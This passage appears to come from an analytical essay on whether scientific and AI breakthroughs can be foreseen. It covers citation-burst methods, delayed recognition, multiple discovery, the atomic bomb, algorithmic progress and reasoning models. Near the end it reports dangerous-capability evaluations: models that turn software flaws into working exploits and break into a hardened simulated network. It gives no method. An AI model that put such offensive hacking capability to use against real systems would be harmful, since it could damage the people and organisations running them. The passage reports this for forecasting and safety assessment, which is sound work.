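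Hindsight is least reliable for the most recent years, because people compiling a list may not yet have recognised some important innovations. Suppose innovations arrive at a steady three a decade and take 30 years on average to be recognised, with the same chance of recognition each year. A list compiled in 1980 would include about 1.7 from the 1950s, 1.2 from the 1960s and 0.5 from the 1970s. Someone who took 0.5 a decade as the current rate would put the chance of a breakthrough in the next year at about 5 per cent, instead of the true 26 per cent.

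## How early breakthroughs are recognised

Specialists can take decades to agree that an advance was important, but people preparing safeguards need signs of it sooner, ideally while researchers are still working towards the idea, or at least soon after publication. Citation records show how quickly other researchers usually react to a published idea, and simultaneous discoveries suggest that many ideas come within reach before anyone finds them.

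### Detecting a burst

A citation burst is a period in which researchers cite a paper or topic much more often than usual. Yearly citation counts fluctuate, so a simple cut-off would classify single high years as bursts and split a long burst into several short ones. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) presents a method that reduces both problems.

The method treats a stream of events as switching between a normal rate and a high rate. A computer looks for the sequence of rates that best fits the data, with a penalty for each switch. In the version for papers that appear in batches, only switches to the high rate carry a penalty.

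Suppose 100 papers appear in a field each year, and 40 of the 800 papers published over eight years cite a certain idea. The normal rate *p* is then 5 per cent, and we can set the high rate at twice that. If *r* of the year's *d* papers cite the idea, treating that year as part of a burst improves the fit by:

*r* ln 2 + (*d* − *r*) ln[(1 − 2*p*)/(1 − *p*)]

| Year | Papers citing the idea | Improvement in fit | Best state |
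|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4.66 | Normal |
| 2 | 2 | −3.91 | Normal |
| 3 | 1 | −4.66 | Normal |
| 4 | 11 | 2.81 | High |
| 5 | 6 | −0.92 | High |
| 6 | 12 | 3.56 | High |
| 7 | 5 | −1.67 | Normal |
| 8 | 2 | −3.91 | Normal |

Each switch up to the burst rate adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of years, here ln 8, or 2.08. Year 5 fits the normal rate slightly better, but treating years 4 and 6 as separate bursts would lower the total by only 0.92 and add another penalty of 2.08. The method therefore finds a single burst from year 4 to year 6. Someone who ran it at the end of year 4 would already have found the burst, but someone who ran it in year 3 would have found nothing.

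Kleinberg tried the method on the titles of computer science papers. At two theory conferences, a burst for "quantum" began in 1996 and was still going when his data ended in 2001. But "how" and "some" also had bursts, because fashions in titles changed. A burst shows that people have started paying attention to something, but not whether it matters.

### The first few years

In physics, sharp rises in a paper's citations mostly come early. Eom and Fortunato (2011), in *Characterizing and modeling citation dynamics*, studied papers in the American Physical Society's journals and counted a large burst whenever a paper's new citations in one year exceeded three times its previous total. More than 90 per cent of these bursts came within four years of publication. But this definition favours young papers, because a paper with two citations needs only seven more in a year to qualify, while one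 with 100 needs at least 301.

Other evidence suggests a delay of a few years. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) reports that many well-cited papers receive most of their credit within three to five years. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found almost no relationship between how late scientists recognised a paper and how late inventors did, with a correlation of 0.09. Anyone who watches only patents could therefore miss an idea that scientists have already taken up.

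Early citations can help predict some kinds of later use. Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, trained a model to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would eventually cite a paper. Using data from the two years after publication, the model was right 84 per cent of the time. However, clinical articles probably cite only a minority of papers, so a model that always predicted "no" would also be right most of the time. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that were correct with the share of clinically cited papers it identified, was 0.56 out of 1.

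If the model found 56 per cent of the papers that clinical articles eventually cite, and 56 per cent of its picks were correct, the counts for 1,000 papers would be roughly as follows: clinical articles would cite 182, the model would pick 182, and 102 would be on both lists. Predicting "no" for every paper would be right about 82 per cent of the time but would find none of the cited papers. The model is therefore useful for shortening a reading list, but it would miss too many papers to serve as an alarm.

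### Signals in medical research

Willis and other researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have tried to spot breakthroughs before they happen, as Willis explains in *Making Our Own Luck*. They sorted about 18 million biomedical papers into roughly 50,000 topics, chose 21 breakthroughs to study, and rebuilt the map of topics as it would have looked in each earlier year. In every case they found a burst of papers on a new and fast-changing topic, with researchers moving in from other areas and many of the papers quickly becoming influential.

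This signal appeared an average of five years before the breakthrough. *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Willis's article, gives a maximum of twelve years. The team searched for all such signals from 1994 to 1997, found 18, and traced 17 to a later breakthrough. Willis describes one apparent false positive, the development of the painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex. Researchers later linked Vioxx to serious heart problems, and its manufacturer withdrew it.

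A success rate of 17 out of 18 is impressive, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 73 per cent. The rate also doesn't count breakthroughs that came without a signal, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a warning. Willis accepts that the method may miss some breakthroughs.

The lead time also depends on which event counts as the breakthrough. Jeffrey Friedman's team identified the gene for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, in 1994. In 1995, three prominent papers showed what the hormone did, and the signal became clear in the data for 1996. Friedman shared a Lasker Award for the work in 2010, so the signal came 14 years before the prize but two years after the discovery.

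Drug development allows longer forecasts. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* reports that many signs of a future treatment appear at least 13 years ahead, before mid-stage clinical trials begin. But a drug has to pass years of trials after its discovery, which gives forecasters time they wouldn't have with a new algorithm.

The NIH now has a tool that scans more than 35 million publications for topics likely to produce a breakthrough within two to twelve years. If funders start rewarding topics that show the signal it looks for, researchers will have a reason to imitate that signal. Traag makes the more general point that indicators can stop being valid once people act on them.

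### Papers recognised decades late

Some important papers attract little attention for decades and then become famous. People who study citations call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how late a paper's recognition came with a "beauty coefficient":

*B* = Σ (ℓ*ₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*)

Here *cₜ* is the number of citations the paper receives at age *t*, and ℓ*ₜ* is the height at that age of a straight line drawn from its citation count in the year of publication to its highest yearly count. The sum runs from publication to that peak. Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 10 citations in its first six years. The line rises by 2 a year, so the terms are 0, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 0, and *B* is 14. A paper whose citations rose steadily to 10 would score 0.

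If a paper has no citations until it peaks at *c* citations at age *m*, the formula reduces to *c*(*m* − 1)/2. A paper with no citations for fifty years and then 100 in the next year would score 2,450. The table shows some of the highest scores among the 22 million papers that Ke and colleagues studied. They dated each paper's awakening to the year when its citations were furthest below the line.

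| Paper | Published | Awakened | Delay (years) | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 96 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 49 | 10,769 |
| Pearson on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 101 | 3,978 |
| Wilson on statistical inference | 1927 | 1999 | 72 | 2,736 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 59 | 2,258 |

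Ke and colleagues found a continuous range from prompt to very late recognition, with no natural point at which a paper becomes a "sleeping beauty". They concluded that sleeping beauties aren't exceptional. But only 1 per cent of papers scored above about 33 on their measure of delayed recognition, and a paper could reach that score with no citations for ten years and then eight in a single year. Long delays are therefore rare among papers in general, but the study doesn't show how rare they are among the most important ones.

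The growth of science probably exaggerates some of the delays. The coefficient uses raw citation counts, and far more papers appeared in 2000 than in 1930, so there were more citations to give. Of the 15 papers with the highest scores, 13 awakened between 1994 and 2007.

Most of the extreme cases of delayed recognition began to attract attention when another field found a use for them. Among the 1,000 papers that scored highest for delayed recognition, about 80 per cent drew at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Hummers and Offeman's recipe for graphite oxide, for example, became valuable after physicists isolated graphene in 2004. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until researchers began using it to test methods for finding communities in networks.

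The longer a paper has gone with few or no citations, the less likely it is to become widely cited. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that the chance falls as a power law, much as long stalls tended to continue in Yin and Wang's data. It is therefore reasonable to ignore most forgotten papers, but a decisive idea could already be in print, and someone watching only for new discoveries would miss it. They would also need to watch for changes elsewhere, such as a new material or cheaper computers, that make an old idea practical.

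### Several discoverers at once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, analysed 264 such "multiples" and argued that they are the normal pattern in science. He thought that when a discovery had only one known author, somebody else would often have made it soon afterwards.

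Chance could produce many multiples (discoveries made independently by two or more people) without making every discovery inevitable. Suppose each idea within reach has one independent discoverer on average, and discoverers are spread among the ideas at random. Under a Poisson distribution, 37 per cent of ideas would have no discoverer, 37 per cent one, 18 per cent two and 8 per cent three or more. A historian could then compile a long list of multiples, even though more than a third of the ideas would go undiscovered.

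*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found that discoveries with many independent finders are more common than random arrivals would produce. This held in all four datasets: Merton's cases of multiple discovery, a later collection of 1,434 cases, records of protein structures, and a new set of 624 cases from citation data. To build the new set, Li, Lin and Wu looked for highly cited papers that had displaced the same earlier work. For instance, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reformulated a result that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931.

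Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their data seem to support only the weaker claim that some problems attract many people able to solve them. A collection of discoveries made more than once leaves out those that only one person made, so it can't show what share of breakthroughs had a second discoverer. Papers that displace the same work may also not be independent. Li and colleagues treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of Watson and Crick's, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

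Citation measures can hide simultaneous discoveries. Suppose two papers report the same discovery, and every later paper cites both of them but nothing earlier. Both score 1 on the disruption index, the highest possible score. If one of the pair also cites the other, the citing paper's score drops to −1, because every later paper now cites both it and one of its references. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) avoids this problem by using the wider citation network to compare the work a paper built on with the work that followed it. It examines the ten papers whose scores differed most between the two measures, and all ten involved either simultaneous discovery or a single discovery that its authors had split between two papers.

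Multiples, in which several people independently make the same discovery, suggest that discoveries are foreseeable, because the ingredients must have been available before anyone combined them. But the people best placed to see a discovery coming were often those about to make it, and even they may not have known about each other. Outsiders could see the same ingredients without realising that they could be combined.

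Frequent independent discoveries of the same idea also imply that little time passes between an idea becoming discoverable and someone finding it. Suppose five groups could each find an idea, and each would take five years on average. If their successes come at random, the first comes after one year on average. With 50 such groups, it comes after about five weeks. A long warning would therefore have to come from tracking an idea's prerequisites as they accumulate, which takes expert knowledge of what is still missing.

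### The atomic bomb

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London the next day. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of a way to prove Rutherford wrong. If an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would keep growing on its own.

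Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret. He didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and by late 1938 he still hadn't found one in his experiments.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split. News of fission spread among physicists in January 1939. By that spring, groups in Paris and New York had independently shown that fission released extra neutrons, which Szilard's chain reaction required. Szilard asked the Paris group to keep its results secret, but it published them anyway.

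Physicists still disagreed about whether a bomb was practical. Many thought it would need tons of uranium, until Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in March 1940 that about a kilogram of one rare form might be enough. Their figure was too low, but it made it seem possible that an aircraft could carry a bomb. The United States began an industrial-scale effort to build one in 1942. It tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, then dropped two on Japan on 6 and 9 August.

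Before nuclear weapons, explosives had taken roughly a thousand years to go from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) puts the bomb dropped on Nagasaki at about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure, and the figure for 1960 at 5 million.

Past progress in explosives gave no sign of the jump in power that nuclear weapons brought, but physicists knew that nuclear reactions released vastly more energy than chemical ones. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump mainly to that difference. Experts could therefore have predicted roughly how powerful a nuclear explosive would be long before they could agree on whether anyone could make one.

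The jump did not show up in costs even afterwards. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development costs, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers a complete bomb and the second covers only the explosive.

People inside the bomb project could predict quite precisely when they would cross one important threshold, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. A pile of uranium and graphite multiplies neutrons by a factor *k* in each generation. While *k* is below 1, a stray neutron leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team tracked this multiplication as they built a pile in Chicago, so they could estimate in advance which layer would take it past the threshold,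 which it crossed on 2 December 1942. Grace explains that when Yudkowsky compares AI to nuclear physics, he means this sudden change from a nearly inert pile to a highly reactive one, not the jump in explosive power.

### Who had notice

The amount of notice before the first test depended on who was looking.

| Group | Earliest strong sign | Notice before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | His idea of a chain reaction, September 1933 | 11 years 10 months |
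| Nuclear physicists | News of fission, January 1939 | 6 years 6 months |
| US president | A letter signed by Albert Einstein, October 1939 | 5 years 9 months |
| Most of the public | News of Hiroshima, August 1945 | None |

Szilard's figure is generous, because in 1933 he had an idea but no evidence that any element would make it work. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* says that physicists generally believed nuclear weapons were plausible from about 1939. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that even physicists had mostly thought such weapons impossible only a few years before the bombings.

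Newspapers reported fission in 1939, and some speculated about its uses, so the public had hints. Scientists and governments then stopped publishing what they learned, and the public lost most of its warning just as the evidence was becoming strong.

The US government built an atomic bomb in nearly six years, even though it spent only $6,000 on the first experiments it funded. Governments took longer to agree on how to control such weapons. They had no international limits in place in 1945, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't open for signature until 1968.

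### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. People who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works partly because everyone who hears it knows that it's now socially acceptable to react.

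In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that experts will keep disagreeing about how close AGI is until very late, so people who wait for a consensus will wait too long. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and two years later they flew their own aeroplane. In 1939 Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility, and three years later he ran the first one.

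The nuclear case supports Yudkowsky's view as it applies to the public, most of whom learned about the bomb only after its use. It also shows that leading experts can forecast poorly, since Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive. But the discovery of fission was close to a fire alarm for nuclear physicists. Within months, many had changed their research and several governments had started looking into uranium. The discovery was a laboratory result that specialists could check themselves, and it came more than six years before the bomb.

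A common objection is that Yudkowsky chose his examples because they were surprising. People remember Wright's forecast because it was so wrong, but nobody tells stories about forecasts that were about right. Experts and governments have also expected advances too soon. Willis mentions the American "war on cancer" of 1971, which began on the assumption that a cure could come within a decade, and the push for a commercial fusion plant by the mid-1990s.

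Nuclear weapons may also be an unusually bad case for early warning. Bomb material was so scarce and expensive that the builders had little reason to make a weak bomb first. AI, by contrast, has gone through many weaker versions in public, as the aeroplane did.

The objection weakens some of Yudkowsky's claims more than others. Suppose experts say that each of 100 technologies is at least 20 years away, and five of them arrive within five years. Someone could write an essay about only those five, although the experts were right that the other 95 wouldn't arrive within five years. Yudkowsky's examples therefore can't show that experts usually fail to see a breakthrough coming, or that AGI will arrive without a clear sign. To find out how often experts miss breakthroughs, researchers would have to collect old forecasts for many technologies, including ones that never arrived.

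Yudkowsky's practical advice is to stop treating the lack of a consensus as proof that there is plenty of time. Even a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about that could be reason enough to follow it. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi in 1939 what he meant by a remote possibility, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it.

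## Whether AI progress has been lumpy

Researchers can test whether progress is lumpy or smooth more directly in AI than in most other fields. They can rebuild an old algorithm, train it alongside a new one and measure how much computing power the new idea saves. They can also give each new model the same tests as the last one, so a jump in performance should show up quickly.

### Taking a language model apart

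In 2024 a team led by Anson Ho estimated that better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas had produced this reduction.

The researchers started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns during training. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text as well as the original. The ratio of the older version's compute to the original's is the modern component's compute-equivalent gain.

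| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A better rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67 |
| A better way of encoding word order | 1.44 |
| A better function for shaping each neuron's output | 1.17 |
| A better schedule for the size of training steps | Under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply neatly. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, much less than the 3.55-fold loss predicted from reversing each one separately. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Removing ideas one at a time can therefore make each look more important than it was.

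None of these components came close to explaining a 22,000-fold gain, so Gundlach and colleagues next compared how transformers and the older LSTM networks improve with scale. Every model's prediction error has a floor, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Above that floor, the error of both designs followed a power law:

excess error = *A* × *C*^−α

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute cut the transformer's excess error by 19 per cent and the LSTM's by 14 per cent. An LSTM's compute must rise by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match the improvement a transformer gets from a tenfold increase, so the transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each such increase. A transformer with 2017-style components had an α of 0.089, so later refinements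 barely changed the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations and added estimates for ideas they couldn't test. This gave a total gain of 3,360 times.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
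| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The transformer and the rebalancing together give 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300. The base-10 logarithm of 1,300 is 3.11, which is 88 per cent of 3.53.

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Suppose one idea cuts compute tenfold and another halves it, starting from 100 units. If the tenfold idea comes first, it saves 90 units and the other saves 5. If it comes second, it saves 45 and the other saves 50. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold idea gets 77 per cent of the credit in either order.

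### How firm the 88 per cent is

The largest models in the scaling experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation from them matters. They made the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed to the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the transformer and the rebalancing accounted for most of the gain throughout that range.

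The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing assumes that developers had been following the mistaken rule, which is unclear for many models.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which is their most serious omission. Patel and Han credit data with most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. But the omitted improvements would have to multiply to about 500-fold to push the transformer and the rebalancing below half of the logarithmic total. If the true total was Ho's 22,000-fold and all of the shortfall came from small improvements, the two changes would still account for 72 per cent of it on the same logarithmic scale. It seems fairly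 safe to conclude that progress in language model algorithms up to 2023 was lumpy, though the figure of 88 per cent is much less certain. The study doesn't cover later years.

### One large idea, spread over years

This result supports Yudkowsky on the size of ideas, because one architecture change outweighed all the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues measured. But it supports Hanson on what people would have seen at the time, because the gain came only as training budgets grew, which they did about fourfold a year.

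It also means that a smooth trend is poor evidence of many small ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers training the same modern design every year with a growing budget. The design appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, even though nobody changes it, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. A forecaster who saw only the comparison with the LSTM could wrongly conclude that developers were steadily finding new ideas.

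A large idea can also look modest when it is new, if people first test it on small models. If the fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM held for models smaller than those in the experiments, they would cross at around 10¹³ operations, and below that the LSTM would be the better design. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who tested such algorithms only on small models would reject them, and only a developer willing to pay for a large experiment would discover that they help.

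### Straight lines on combined tests

Single tests are a poor way to follow AI over many years, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They gave each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, then chose the values that best fitted this formula:

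score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On a test with a slope of 4, a model half a unit more capable would score 88 per cent, and a model half a unit less capable would score 12 per cent. Because the tests overlap in difficulty, the scale can compare models that never took the same test.

The capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line, even though the method uses no dates. It rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The line is straight only on this scale. On METR's measure of task length, an increase of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long.

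Ho and colleagues also separated the effect of algorithms from that of compute. Among models trained with the same recipe, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 units. Better algorithms and data added about 0.30 units a year at fixed compute, equivalent to a sixfold cut each year in the compute needed for a given capability. The plausible range for that yearly cut runs from none to fiftyfold. The calculation assumes that an algorithm helps large and small models equally, but Gundlach and colleagues found this to be false for the transformer.

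By these figures, a 352-fold saving in compute is worth roughly one unit on the scale, or 1.8 years of progress. If developers had discovered the transformer only in 2023 and trained it at full size immediately, the best score might have jumped by that much. Scott Alexander points out that companies now have the computers to train the next large idea at full size immediately. The transformer's slow rise may therefore not be a good guide to what comes next.

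Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If training compute has grown less than outsiders thought, then less of the recent progress can be explained by old ideas like the transformer becoming more valuable with scale, and more must be explained by newer ideas. Kaplan's statement is about the total effect of the newer ideas, so they could be many small ones or a few large ones.

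### What reasoning models changed

The clearest candidate for a large new idea since 2023 is the reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is trained towards the correct ones. OpenAI released the first, o1, in late 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of earlier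 data.

Understanding AI's list of task lengths shows the same change. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do programming tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. Twenty-one months later, o1 reached 40 minutes, and eight months after that, GPT-5 reached three hours. The doubling time for task length therefore fell from about six months to under four.

Figures from Kaplan's article suggest that the new training method caused much of the gain. The table shows figures from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), by the Japanese news site oaoage. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Capability is measured on Anthropic's own combined index.

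| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 is 15.5 points more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but is less capable than o1. Anthropic's models were gaining about 15.5 points a year before late 2025, so the step from GPT-4o to o1 equals about a year of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that increase also equals about a year of progress at the rate before the acceleration.

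Reasoning models therefore look like a moderately large advance that caused a small jump and a lasting increase in the speed of progress. A jump of one year would have been far too small for AI Impacts to count. The faster trend matters more, because at twice the old speed, a forecast based on the old trend falls another year behind every year.

It is unclear how general the acceleration was. All three measures that showed it focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

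The timing also makes the acceleration hard to attribute to o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, months before o1, and the acceleration in METR's task lengths to October. Several things changed that year, and the estimated date of a break can easily be off by a few months when only a handful of models set records.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect an acceleration, using artificial data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. With a moderate amount of noise, detection took two to three months. But when progress hadn't accelerated, the method raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time. If it catches 90 per cent of real accelerations, and one is under way in a tenth of the periods it examines, only about one alarm in five would be real.

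### A faster fall in prediction error

Progress in pretraining seems to have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

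Nine months at the new rate would produce as much improvement as 5.3 years at the old one, putting the models about four and a half years ahead of the earlier trend. Reasoning models caused a far smaller departure from trend. But this improvement was spread over several models, so it looks more like faster progress than a single jump.

OpenAI measured these models on text from its own codebase, so the acceleration may be weaker for other kinds of writing. Loss also doesn't reliably predict what a finished model can do, as GPT-4.5 shows. In another example, which Kaplan gives from Anthropic, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, according to oaoage, but had capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

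Anthropic's latest results show large gains, as OpenAI's do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Because both companies saw large gains in the same year, a quirk of one company's test is a less likely explanation. The results don't show whether the companies found the same large idea, found different ones or simply trained bigger models.

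### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and other researchers reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew. Small models failed completely at tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, while larger ones succeeded. The researchers called these abilities emergent. If models often gained abilities this way, steady improvement at predicting text would give no warning of what the next model could do.

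Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often came from the scoring. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, develop the argument mathematically. Suppose a correct answer needs *T* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a single wrong token spoils it. If the errors are independent and *L* is the loss above its floor, the chance of a correct answer is:

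accuracy = *e*^(−*LT*)

The table shows what happens as the loss repeatedly halves.

| Loss above the floor | Accuracy on a 5-token answer | Accuracy on a 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.04 | 82% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.005 | 98% | 61% |

Someone who tested only long answers would see no progress at first and then a steep rise in scores, even though the model was improving steadily. Giving partial credit for each correct token would reveal the early progress.

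The argument explains steep curves better than it explains sudden events. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the loss takes about 90 times as much training compute. If training compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, each halving takes about 1.4 years. Accuracy on the long answers would therefore take about four years to rise from 2 to 61 per cent. A jump from complete failure to complete success on a test within months needs further explanation, such as reinforcement learning, which can make a model more reliable without changing its pretraining loss.

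People also disagree about which kind of score matters. A partly correct proof can be useful to a mathematician, but an attack on a computer network that fails at the last step may do no damage. For such dangers, the pass-or-fail score is closer to what people care about. The smooth score is useful mainly for predicting it, and only if someone chose the right smooth measure in advance. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) still lists the unpredictable appearance of new capabilities among the technical obstacles to managing AI risk, which seems right even if Schaeffer is correct about the scoring.

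### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

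An exploit either works or doesn't, so part of the jump could come from crossing a threshold. But progress was also faster than usual on Anthropic's combined index, which draws on many tests. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of about four months.

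Whether this was a new trend depends on where the old one is taken to end. Anthropic's figures show growth rising 1.9-fold if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3-fold if it comes at Opus 4.6. The higher estimate depends almost entirely on one model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also looked for signs of acceleration outside the tests. Revenue seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

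METR (2026) found in August that disclosures of software flaws had risen sharply, while databases of flaws that attackers had used were growing much more slowly. The slower growth is only weak evidence against a jump in ability, because Anthropic had restricted who could use the model and attacks may take time to appear in the databases.

A seven-month discontinuity is small by historical standards, but in a field where ability doubles every four months, a system that far ahead of trend is more than three times as capable as expected.

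### The hardest test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest network so far, which has strong security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. The next two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

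On a pass-or-fail measure, results went from complete failure to complete success between one model and the next. Time and cost measure the change more finely. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
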